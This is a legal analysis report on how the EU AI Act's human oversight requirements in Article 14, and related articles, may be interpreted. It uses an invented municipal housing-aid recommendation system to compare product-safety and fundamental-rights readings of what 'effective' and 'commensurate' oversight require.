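# Effective and proportionate human oversight under the EU AI Act: how the legal terms are read

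## The text of Article 14 and who may interpret it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI by risk: it bans a few uses outright, places strict requirements on a limited class of "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other systems with few duties or none. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while they operate, so that they can catch and correct problems. The article uses general terms, such as "effectively overseen" and "commensurate", without defining them. Companies that sell these systems, public bodies that use them and inspectors who check them must each decide what the terms require, and they may well decide differently.

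### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1), with Annex I, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. Medical devices are a typical example. Article 6(2), with Annex III, covers AI that the provider intends for a use on a closed list. The list spans eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

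Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends heavily on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid this classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote those uses.

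The Act splits the duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that one organisation can hold both roles. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

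The rest of this report uses an invented case as a test. A city uses an AI system that reads applications for housing aid and recommends granting or refusing each one. The system handles 6,000 applications a month, and 300 of its recommendations, one in twenty, are wrong, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Six reviewers have 720 working hours a month between them, or 7.2 minutes per application if they look at every file and do nothing else. A software company is the provider, the city is the deployer, and the six reviewers are the overseers, meaning the people the city assigns to carry out human oversight.

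The system falls under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public assistance. This holds even if the software only makes recommendations and a city employee takes every decision. In paragraphs 70 and 71 of its draft, the European Commission writes that classification under Annex III depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and that a human in the process does not change the purpose. The Act requires human oversight of a system once it is classed as high-risk. The Commission's reasoning is sound, because if a reviewer's presence took a system out of the class, the oversight duty would disappear wherever someone complied with it.

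Human involvement can still matter in one indirect way. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system does not profile people and meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The type and degree of human involvement may help the provider show that the task is that narrow. Adding a human sign-off to a system that does more is not enough. A tool that only sorted the city's incoming applications by postcode might qualify, but one that recommended refusing a family housing aid would not, because the recommendation bears directly on the outcome of an individual case.

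### Article 14, phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the consolidated text of the article as at 27 July 2026. It opens with a short summary that the Commission labels as not legally binding, and that summary differs from the article in at least one important word.

**Article 14(1)** requires the provider to design and develop the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must make oversight possible whether or not the deployer later oversees the system well. The overseers must be natural persons, so a second AI system cannot be the only overseer, but people may use software to help them. Because people must be able to oversee the system during use, testing it before the sale is not enough.

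It is much harder to say what "effectively" adds. On one reading, the housing-aid system complies if the reviewers have the information and controls they need to catch a wrong refusal. On another, it complies only if they do catch wrong refusals, at some rate the article does not specify. The software company could prove compliance under the first reading by demonstrating its interface, but proof under the second would need measurements of real people at work.

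Under **Article 14(2)**, human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Taken literally, preventing these risks would mean that none of the 300 wrong recommendations ever harms an applicant. Minimising them allows some harm, but the paragraph sets no figure and leaves open whether the city may count the cost of more reviewers when it works out how low the minimum is. Because the duty is only to "aim" at these results, a single harmful error does not prove that the aim was missing. The paragraph also covers only risks to the listed interests, so paying a household money it has no right to is an error, but not obviously one that falls under Article 14(2).

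Article 14(2) also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected. If the city began to use the housing recommendations to pick households for fraud inspections, a careful provider might have foreseen this. The paragraph adds that oversight matters "in particular" where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality, transparency and accuracy. Lawyers call these remaining risks residual risk. The words "in particular" make residual risk the main object of oversight, but not the only one. The software company therefore cannot meet its oversight duty by improving accuracy alone. If it brings the error rate down to 5%, reviewers are still needed to catch the remaining errors.

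Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. It gives no scale for these factors, no way to weigh them against each other, and no threshold above which a particular measure becomes compulsory. The Commission's summary replaces "commensurate" with "proportional". The words are close in meaning, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law under which a burden must not go further than its purpose requires. A city that can afford only six reviewers could therefore use "proportional" to argue that hiring more would cost too much. "Commensurate" can mean simply that the measures must match the danger.

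The same paragraph allows either or both of two types of measure. The provider can build measures into the system, when technically feasible, or identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. In both cases, the provider must identify the measures before the system reaches the market. The software company could program the screen so that a reviewer sees the applicant's documents before the recommendation. It could also specify in its instructions that a second person must check every refusal. Under this wording, it cannot sell the system and leave the city to work out from scratch how to oversee it.

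**Article 14(4)** lists five things that the overseers must be able to do. The provider must supply the system to the deployer in such a way that it enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Words left open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance | "properly understand", "relevant", "duly monitor" |
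| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output | "remain aware" |
| (c) | Interpret the output, taking account of the available tools and methods | "correctly interpret" |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "in any particular situation" |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system through a stop button or similar procedure | "safe state" |

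The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which introduces the list of five abilities, may be the most consequential in the article. It could mean that every high-risk system must offer all five, with the degree adjusted to the case. It could also mean that a provider may leave out an ability that would serve little purpose. A stop button has an obvious use on a machine that can injure someone. But when software produces a recommendation for a person to read, stopping it protects applicants only if the deployer has another way to process their files. The grammar favours neither reading, because the phrase comes before all five points and applies to each of them.

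Overseers must "properly understand" only the system's *relevant* capacities and limitations. A housing reviewer, for example, can know that a model performs badly on applicants with irregular income without knowing how it calculates its results. It is an open question how much less than an engineer a reviewer can know and still properly understand the system. The word "enabled" also limits the provider's duty. The provider can warn reviewers about automation bias and design the screen to counteract it, but it cannot ensure that a reviewer is still alert on her fortieth file of the day.

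Nor does the article settle how the list relates to the first paragraph. Its opening words state that it serves "the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". A provider will want to treat the list as complete, so that a system with all five features is by definition one that people can effectively oversee. An inspector could answer that the list only serves the general requirement, and that a system may have every feature and still defeat its overseers in practice. (Article 14(5) adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.)

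### What Article 26 and Recital 73 add

Article 14 regulates what the provider delivers, but actual oversight depends on the deployer, whose duties are in Article 26 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). Deployers must use the system according to its instructions (Article 26(1)) and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2)). Other paragraphs require them to monitor the system, suspend its use if it may create a risk even when used correctly, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

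Each of the four requirements in Article 26(2) addresses a way oversight can fail. A reviewer may lack the skill to see that a recommendation is wrong, or may see it and lack the authority to depart from it. "Support" is the broadest of the four and the most likely to be disputed. The paragraph does not mention working time, but if "support" includes it, the city's 7.2 minutes per application become a legal question as well as a budgetary one.

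Article 26(3), however, provides that the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are without prejudice to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities to implement "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". On that wording, the city may choose who reviews which files, in what order and from which office. The city could also argue that the number of reviewers is its own decision, but it is hard to see how this freedom would protect a staffing plan under which nobody could carry out the measures in the instructions.

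The recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the front of an EU regulation, help courts to read the articles but impose no duties of their own. Recital 73, on human oversight, goes further than Article 14 in some respects. It states that, where appropriate, the provider's measures should guarantee that the system has operational constraints it cannot override itself and that it responds to the human operator. Article 14 does not explicitly state either point. The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. This suggests that, besides giving a reviewer an override button, the software should help her to recognise the files on which she ought to use it.

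Under the recital, the provider's measures should also guarantee the overseers' competence, training and authority, whereas Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for choosing suitable people. The two provisions are consistent if the provider specifies what an overseer of the system needs to know and be allowed to do, and the deployer finds or trains someone who meets that description. A city that received no such specification could fairly complain that the company had not done its part.

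### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act but did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's page marks new and amended passages, and none are in Article 14. The regulation's list of changes includes neither Article 14 nor Article 26.

The start date for the high-risk requirements moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the housing-aid software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities.

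Public bodies may have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system that was already on the market before the relevant date of application comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The relevant marketing date is when the provider first marketed that type and model, so the city could buy its copy in 2028 and still have until 2030 if the company had lawfully sold the same unchanged model to another city before December 2027. The rest of the example assumes that the duties already apply.

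The text of Article 14 is unchanged, but it may apply less fully to some products. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where sectoral law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be applied in a limited way. This power covers products in Section A of Annex I, and its use must not lower the overall level of protection. Machinery is no longer in Section A, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. Neither change affects Annex III systems.

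The amendment to Article 4 on AI literacy could also mislead deployers. The article sets a general duty to see that staff understand the AI they use. It now requires only measures that support literacy, and the European Union added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. Article 26(2) does not include this exception. The city may be less strict about what its press office knows about chatbots, but the six people who oversee the housing system must still have the competence necessary for that job.

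### Who may interpret the text

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. It has not ruled on Article 14, and none of the cases known to have reached it concerns that article. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two cases, which to his knowledge are the first before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both come from the district court in Sofia and concern Article 86, which gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation.

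One of them arose from a telephone company's claim against a customer. The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), deal mainly with automated invoices and consumer law, though one concerns whether a judge must be able to review an automated decision. The other case is closer to oversight. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, an expert witness in a dispute between two insurers used software to produce his report, and the Bulgarian court asks whether it may rely on the report if he checked the result against his own professional knowledge. The answer could indicate how much human checking the Court expects, although it would concern Article 86 and expert evidence. The Bulgarian court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. If the Court allows that, a national court could refer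 a question about Article 14 before December 2027. The case was still pending in August 2026.

The Commission ranks below the Court as an interpreter and issues guidelines. Article 96(1)(a), as amended, directs it to cover the application of Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both halves of the oversight rules. The amendment sets no deadline for these guidelines, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address only which systems are high-risk, and it announced separate guidelines on the requirements for a later date. It also stated that the guidelines are not binding.

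The Commission extended the consultation on its draft classification guidelines from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and on the last day sixteen arbitral institutions warned in a joint letter that the draft could impose duties on the wrong actors, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an update from that summer, lists the Commission's transparency guidelines as final, the classification guidelines as a draft, and no guidelines on the high-risk requirements. A final version may have replaced paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, so it is worth checking for one before relying on them.

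The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but Article 99(1) requires Member States to take them into account when they enforce penalties. A provider that ignores them therefore takes a risk, even if a court might eventually prefer the provider's reading.

National authorities will probably be the first to apply Article 14 to an actual system. Article 70(8) also allows them to publish advice, taking into account guidance from the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of Member State representatives. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guide on human oversight. The guide is good evidence of how AESIA would approach a case, but much weaker evidence of how Poland's authority would.

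The housing-aid system could have two supervisors. If one company or corporate group developed both the software and the general-purpose AI model underneath it, the amended Article 75 makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of the provider. The city, as a separate deployer, stays under its national authority. The AI Office would then judge whether people can effectively oversee the software, while a national inspector would judge whether the six reviewers have the competence and support to do so. The two could interpret "effectively" differently.

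Technical standards do not interpret the Act, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply. No harmonised standard yet covers human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

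Because the bodies with formal authority have said so little about Article 14, much of the detailed work on it comes from scholars, whose readings are not binding. They use the same methods of interpretation as a court. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the AI rules, lists these methods: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that a rule should have practical effect. These two principles can conflict when applied to Article 14, because *effet utile* counts against any reading under which the system would pass even if the city's reviewers approved all 300 errors, while proportionality counts against a reading that no city could afford.

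The literature also needs checking against the current text. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, analyse the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so their conclusions apply to the final Act only where the wording is the same. Work on the final Act can also change its meaning in paraphrase. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes overseers as overriding decisions "when necessary", but Article 14(4)(d) lets them depart from the output "in any particular situation", with no test of necessity. The paper also describes automation bias as overtrust, whereas Article 14(4)(b) covers automatic reliance as well as over-reliance. For example, a reviewer who accepts a correct recommendation without looking at the file has relied on the system automatically, even if she has not trusted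 it too much in that case.

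## Deciding whether oversight serves product safety or fundamental rights

Article 14(2) lists health, safety and fundamental rights together, but EU law has traditionally protected health and safety by different methods from fundamental rights. Product-safety law lets a manufacturer sell a machine or a toy across the Union once it has reduced the product's dangers to a tolerable level. Fundamental-rights law protects each person, so someone whom an authority has wronged can complain however well the authority treats everyone else.

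The product-safety and fundamental-rights approaches suggest different readings of Article 14. On the product-safety reading, human oversight is one of several risk controls. The provider uses it with testing and good design to reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable under Article 9(5). On the fundamental-rights reading, oversight protects each person the system affects, and a low average error rate does not excuse a wrong done to one of them.

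The difference shows in the housing-aid example when the city counts errors by group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 monthly applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that the system gets 150 of their cases wrong (15%) and 150 of the other 5,000 wrong (3%). The system still makes 300 errors in total, or 5%, but an applicant from the minority is five times as likely as other applicants to receive a wrong recommendation.

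### Oversight as one control among several

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws for the internal market. Recital 9 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) aligns the Act with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product rules, in which the manufacturer checks its own product against the legal requirements and the authorities police the market afterwards. In the AI Act, as Gill-Pedro (2025) explains in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. Member States can require neither more nor less of the provider than the Act does. Someone who favours the product-safety reading can infer that Article 14, as one of the provider's duties, must describe something that a company can build once and sell in every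 Member State.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks, including those to fundamental rights. The provider must remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and training. The residual risk must then be acceptable, a word that the Act does not define. Gill-Pedro observes that terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave companies a great deal of discretion. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes narrowing that discretion by linking acceptable risk to proportionality and to the safety engineer's rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That rule is stricter than a fixed ceiling, because a company whose 5% error rate was within the ceiling would still have to make a cheap change that reduced it to 4%.

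The words "in particular" in Article 14(2) fit this reading, because they direct oversight chiefly at the risks that remain after the other measures. The early history fits it too. Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission's expert group on AI, whose ethics guidelines preceded the Act, treated oversight as one component among several and thought that intensive testing could make up for too little of it. On that view, a software company that tested heavily could justify a smaller team of reviewers. The final Act allows less of this substitution because Article 14 is a separate requirement. More testing may reduce how much oversight is commensurate with the risk, but it cannot replace oversight altogether.

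The way the Act is enforced also suggests that oversight serves product safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the duties with the most force are those an auditor can check, and that enforcement relies mostly on market surveillance and technical standards. The same post describes the Act's procedure for compliant systems that still present a risk as classic product-safety logic. But the procedure can also support a fundamental-rights reading. If an authority may act against a system that meets every requirement because it still endangers people's rights, then the company's judgement that the residual risk is acceptable is not final.

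Article 9(5) also does not let the company use the overall error rate of 5% to excuse the 15% rate among the ethnic minority. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, and wrongly refusing aid to members of the minority is a separate hazard. Suppose that an update cuts the errors among the other 5,000 applicants from 150 to 30 but raises those in the minority from 150 to 170. The overall rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, while the minority's rate rises from 15% to 17%. Under Article 9(5), the company would have to assess the 17% separately, despite the overall improvement.

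The company would still make that judgement itself, at least at first. Gill-Pedro expects providers to see fundamental rights as potential obstacles to their commercial aims, and doubts that providers or standards bodies have the expertise to assess those rights. The expectation about providers is inferred from their incentives, and a company that fears a discrimination scandal also has an incentive to protect those rights. But Article 9 does not stop a provider from judging in good faith that a 15% error rate is acceptable, for instance because caseworkers made more errors before the software arrived.

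### Oversight as protection for each person

Article 14(2) covers risks to health, safety *or* fundamental rights, so it applies to a threat to a right even if nobody's health is in danger. Decisions on public benefits are a standard example. In *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights singles out decisions on who receives benefits or asylum as sensitive areas in which AI can profoundly affect people's rights.

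Article 1 is of limited help. It gives the Act three purposes: to improve the internal market, to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Gill-Pedro ranks protection last. The EU has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights, so he sees their protection more as a condition on the market rules than as an aim of the Act. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU*, Marušić interprets that article, a legal basis for the Act, more broadly, arguing that lawmakers now use it to build a regulated market that incorporates public interests, above all fundamental rights. The ranking may matter less than either side supposes, because a condition can be as binding as an aim. A company that may sell its software only if it protects people's rights has to protect them under either reading.

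Article 27 offers firmer support. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The city would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which people the software is likely to affect, what specific harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Human oversight appears in this assessment as a response to harm to particular groups. If the city listed the minority among those affected but reported only the 5% average, it would struggle to defend its assessment.

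Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. When a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her rights, she can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer cannot answer her with a statistic about other people. But because Article 86 does not entitle her to a different decision, it shows only that the legislators had individuals in mind, and does not prove that every overseer must get every case right.

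The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, and the Member States when they implement EU law. Article 21 prohibits discrimination, including on grounds of ethnic origin, and Article 34 recognises a right to housing assistance under conditions set by EU and national law. Article 16 also protects companies' freedom to conduct a business, and Gill-Pedro expects the courts to weigh this freedom when a national authority orders a provider to withdraw a certified system.

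Charter rights can have limits too, if the law provides for them and they are proportionate. But the law does not provide for a wrong recommendation, because the city's own rules entitle the family to aid and the software has misapplied them. The fundamental-rights reading therefore requires that somebody has a real chance to find and correct each error, but not that the system never errs, which no provider could guarantee.

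The choice between these readings changes what "prevent or minimise" means. On the product-safety reading, the standard in practice is "minimise", which means reducing the number and gravity of harms across all applicants. On the fundamental-rights reading, the two verbs can refer to stages of one case. Reviewers prevent harm if they catch a wrong refusal before the city sends it out, and minimise it if they reverse the refusal before the family loses its home. The product-safety reading fits the wording better, because the object of both verbs is "risks", which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition covers what may happen to people in general and does not cover a wrong that one of them has already suffered.

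Two further texts give only limited support to the fundamental-rights reading. In 2023 the EU institutions adopted a *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles*, under which, as Griesel and Matschak describe it, human oversight should cover all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. The declaration is a political commitment without legal force, and it also refers to proportionate measures. Recital 9 of the Act leaves existing rights and remedies "unaffected and fully applicable". A rights lawyer can argue from this that Article 14 must not dilute those rights. A provider can answer that Article 14 need not protect them itself, since an applicant can still appeal against a refusal or sue for discrimination. The provider's argument is stronger, although an appeal helps only the families who know that something went wrong.

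### Two legal traditions in one article

Neither reading accounts for the whole text, and legal scholars trace this to the design of the Act. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They discuss three themes from the literature on law and technology: the pacing problem (law changes more slowly than technology), the regulatory lens, and institutional path dependence (institutions tend to carry on as they began). An earlier working paper on the draft Act, Almada and Petit (2022), *The EU AI Act*, listed a mismatch between means and ends instead of the regulatory lens.

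Article 14 is a fair example of such a mismatch. It aims to protect a housing applicant from an unjust refusal, but it does so through a design requirement on a company that will never meet her, enforced by inspectors whose system was developed around goods. A chapter in a Cambridge handbook, *The European Union's AI Act*, is more critical, concluding that the Act may deliver far less than it promises for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the underlying aim more favourably, as a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights. Someone must still decide how many wrong refusals the benefits justify, and under Article 14 that is initially the provider.

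Gill-Pedro assigns the market logic to the provider's duties and the fundamental-rights logic to the deployer's assessment under Article 27. Member States cannot add to what the Act requires of providers, but in his view Article 27 sets only a minimum. A public authority may assess more than the article lists, and it may decide not to use a system at all. He compares such decisions to the "selling arrangements" in the Court of Justice's 1993 *Keck* judgment, which are national rules on how traders sell goods rather than on the goods themselves. Such rules generally fall outside the law on free movement if they treat all traders alike.

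In the housing case, the software could lawfully be on the market with a residual risk that the company had accepted, and the city could lawfully find the same risk unacceptable for its residents. This result is attractive and fits the way the Act splits oversight between Article 14 and Article 26, but the argument is untested. Recital 1 states that the Act prevents Member States from restricting the use of AI systems unless it authorises them to, so Gill-Pedro has to treat a refusal to buy as something other than a restriction.

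The division has two further weaknesses when applied to oversight. Article 27 does not cover most private companies, so an employer that screens job applicants with AI need not do the assessment, and its applicants would have to rely on Articles 14 and 26 and on discrimination law. The provider's choices also limit what the deployer can do. If the software always shows the recommendation first, the city cannot ask its reviewers to form their own view of a file before seeing the recommendation. A city that wants to protect each applicant therefore needs software that the company designed for that purpose.

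### Oversight as a means to fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) ask in *Better together* what oversight would have to achieve if its purpose included fairness. The Act's binding articles do not define fairness, but Recital 27 describes it in terms of equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and the absence of discriminatory impacts. The researchers find three links between oversight and fairness in the literature. Overseers may correct bias, which serves the right not to suffer discrimination. They give the law a person to hold responsible, since an AI system cannot be liable. They can also bring empathy to a decision by finding out about circumstances the system did not take into account.

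The argument from bias is the closest to the text. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and the Charter includes non-discrimination among them, so the researchers think it reasonable to conclude that oversight should counter discrimination. Empathy needs more care in a benefits office. If the software recommends refusal because an applicant's income record has a three-month gap, a reviewer who phones her may learn that she was in hospital, and that fact improves the decision. If reviewers instead waived the rules for applicants who moved them, decisions would depend on which reviewer handled the case. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish empathy from fairness, which they connect with consistent standards.

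They conclude that the Act supports these aims only in part, and they identify four gaps. Each has at least a partial answer.

- The Act gives the provider most of the say over oversight measures, although the deployer knows the context, and it does not oblige the two to cooperate. The deployer must, however, monitor the system and inform the provider of risks, and the provider must monitor its product after sale. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge the post-sale duty but want the conversation to start before the first use.
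- The oversight that Article 14 describes is mostly technical, and it does not expressly mention organisational measures. For a public deployer, Article 27 fills part of this gap, because the assessment has to describe how the city will carry out oversight.
- The Act does not consider that explanations can make people trust a faulty system more, or that people handle sudden handovers badly. Article 14(4)(b) deals only with automation bias. The researchers' own remedy is broader training and interfaces designed around how people react to automation.
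- No provision gives overseers enough time. The word "support" in Article 26(2) may cover it, but an explicit rule would have been clearer, and the researchers suggest measuring sufficient time by the state of the art in each field.

A more basic objection is that people may be poor at this task even with training, authority and time. Corrêa and colleagues cite Ben Green's work on government algorithms, among other research, and concede that oversight is no panacea. A later section covers experiments on whether reviewers reduce discrimination or add to it. Supporters of the product-safety reading argue instead for correcting the software. If the company brought the minority's error rate down from 15% to 3%, it would prevent 120 wrong recommendations a month before anyone opened a file, and Article 9 puts design changes ahead of other controls. The fundamental-rights reading is compatible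 with this argument and adds only that the city must protect the people who apply before the correction arrives.

### What the housing reviewers would have to notice and do

Suppose the six reviewers divide the files evenly, so that each handles a typical mix of 1,000 files a month. About 167 come from the minority, and 25 of those carry a wrong recommendation. The other 833 also include 25 wrong ones. A reviewer who caught every error would find 25 in each group, which looks like even treatment. The disparity appears only when someone divides the errors by the number of files in each group, which a person reviewing one file at a time has no reason to do.

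Under the fundamental-rights reading, the reviewer's alertness is therefore not enough, and the company or the city has to calculate the rates and show them to her. The company should already have some of the figures, because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Since July 2026, the new Article 4a(2) has allowed deployers of high-risk systems, including the city, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be insufficient, and the city must pseudonymise the sensitive data and delete them when the work is done. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

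The European Union explains the change in a recital, noting that deployers can also cause bias and mentioning eligibility tools that keep certain groups from public services. Article 4a therefore allows the city to count its errors by ethnic origin but does not require it to. A city that adopted the product-safety reading could choose not to count them. On the fundamental-rights reading, the duty to do so has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the Article 27 assessment or from the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which prohibits indirect discrimination in social protection and housing. Even a fivefold gap would not by itself prove a breach of that directive, because the city could try to justify it.

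Oversight that catches the same share of errors in every group reduces errors but not the relative disparity between groups. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in both groups, a figure chosen only for illustration, they correct 180 files and miss 120, 60 in each group. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 2%, which may well be acceptable under Article 9(5). The minority's rate falls to 6% and everyone else's to 1.2%, so the minority still faces five times the risk.

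The city could close the gap without extra staff by shifting reviewers' attention to the minority's files. To reach 2% in each group with the same 180 corrections, the reviewers would have to catch 130 of the 150 errors in the minority and only 50 of the 150 among other applicants. As a result, 40 more applicants outside the minority would receive a wrong result. Under the fundamental-rights reading, equality between groups supports the shift, but the claim of each wronged applicant counts against giving up those 40 corrections. The city can satisfy both demands only with more reviewers or better software. Permanently routing files by ethnic origin would also be legally doubtful, since Article 4a allows the use of such data only for as long as the bias persists.

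| | Product-safety reading | Fundamental-rights reading |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that matter | Residual risk for each hazard and overall, compared with the level the company accepted | Error rate in each group, and every wrong file |
| What the reviewer must notice | Errors beyond what the instructions describe | The mistake in the file before her and, with the city's figures, the pattern across files |
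| What she must do | Override wrong recommendations and report the anomaly | The same, and prompt the city to reopen earlier refusals in the affected group |
| When the city has done enough | When the risk is back at the accepted level | When each applicant has had a real chance of correction and no unjustified gap remains |

### Where the readings agree

In a hospital, the choice between the readings often makes no practical difference to the overseer. Suppose a nurse oversees an AI system that controls an infusion pump and adjusts a patient's sedative. If the dose climbs too high, the patient may stop breathing. On the product-safety reading this is a danger to health, and on the fundamental-rights reading it threatens the patient's life and physical integrity, which Articles 2 and 3 of the Charter protect. On either reading, the nurse must notice the overdose and stop the pump, even if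 the pump is reliable on average.

A factory press that stops when a hand enters it works the same way, but since the July 2026 amendment the oversight duty for such machines has come from the EU's machinery rules rather than directly from Article 14.

The agreement depends on the harm in these cases being physical, visible to the overseer, and something she can stop on the spot. In the housing office, a wrong refusal looks the same on the screen as a correct one, and the family it harms is elsewhere. If the pump's software overdosed patients with low body weight more often than others, the nurse's task at the bedside would not change, but the manufacturer would face the same question about averages as the housing software company.

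Product safety and fundamental rights also cover different kinds of harm. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification describe the test for AI in regulated products as "safety-based". Under that test, purely financial loss does not count as endangering people, but harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma, does. The housing software is high-risk because it is on the Annex III list instead, and a wrongly refused family first loses money. If an inspector applied the product test to Article 14(2), most of the 300 monthly errors would fall outside it, and the six reviewers would have very little left to prevent. For Annex III systems, then, the list of harms has to come from fundamental-rights law, even where the method for reducing them comes from product safety.

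## Deciding what makes oversight effective

For the housing-aid system, the main harm that oversight must address is the wrongful refusal of a family that qualifies. Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and the family's protection depends largely on which of three plausible readings of that word applies. The capability reading requires that the system allow effective oversight, whether or not anyone carries it out well. The result reading requires that oversight in fact reduce the harms in Article 14(2). The conditions reading requires that overseers have the knowledge, powers and working conditions they need to do the job.

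The choice matters most when a provider has done everything on its side and its users still fail. Suppose the software company displays each applicant's documents beside the recommendation, builds in an override button, describes the kinds of file the system handles badly, and warns about automation bias. The city trains its six reviewers and follows the instructions, but the reviewers still approve most of the wrong refusals.

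### Whether people can oversee the system

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen". This wording requires that effective oversight be possible, which suits a duty on a company that designs the software once and is absent when a reviewer opens a file. The drafting history supports this reading. Griesel and Matschak list the oversight measures that the Commission proposed in its 2020 White Paper on AI: having a person validate an output before it takes effect, having a person review it afterwards, having a person monitor the system with the power to disable it, and building in limits at which the system hands over to a person. These are all arrangements for oversight, and the list sets no success rate for any of them.

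It is hard to decide who "can" oversee the system, and in what circumstances. The word has to refer to the overseers and working conditions that the provider should expect, given the system's intended purpose. Otherwise almost any system would pass, because a retired judge with a whole day for each file would probably catch nearly all of the 300 wrong recommendations. The company sells to housing offices, so it should expect caseworkers with a queue of cases. If a proper check took 25 minutes, the city would need 21 reviewers, and people could effectively oversee the system only in an office with that many reviewers. The company would at least have to tell its buyers this.

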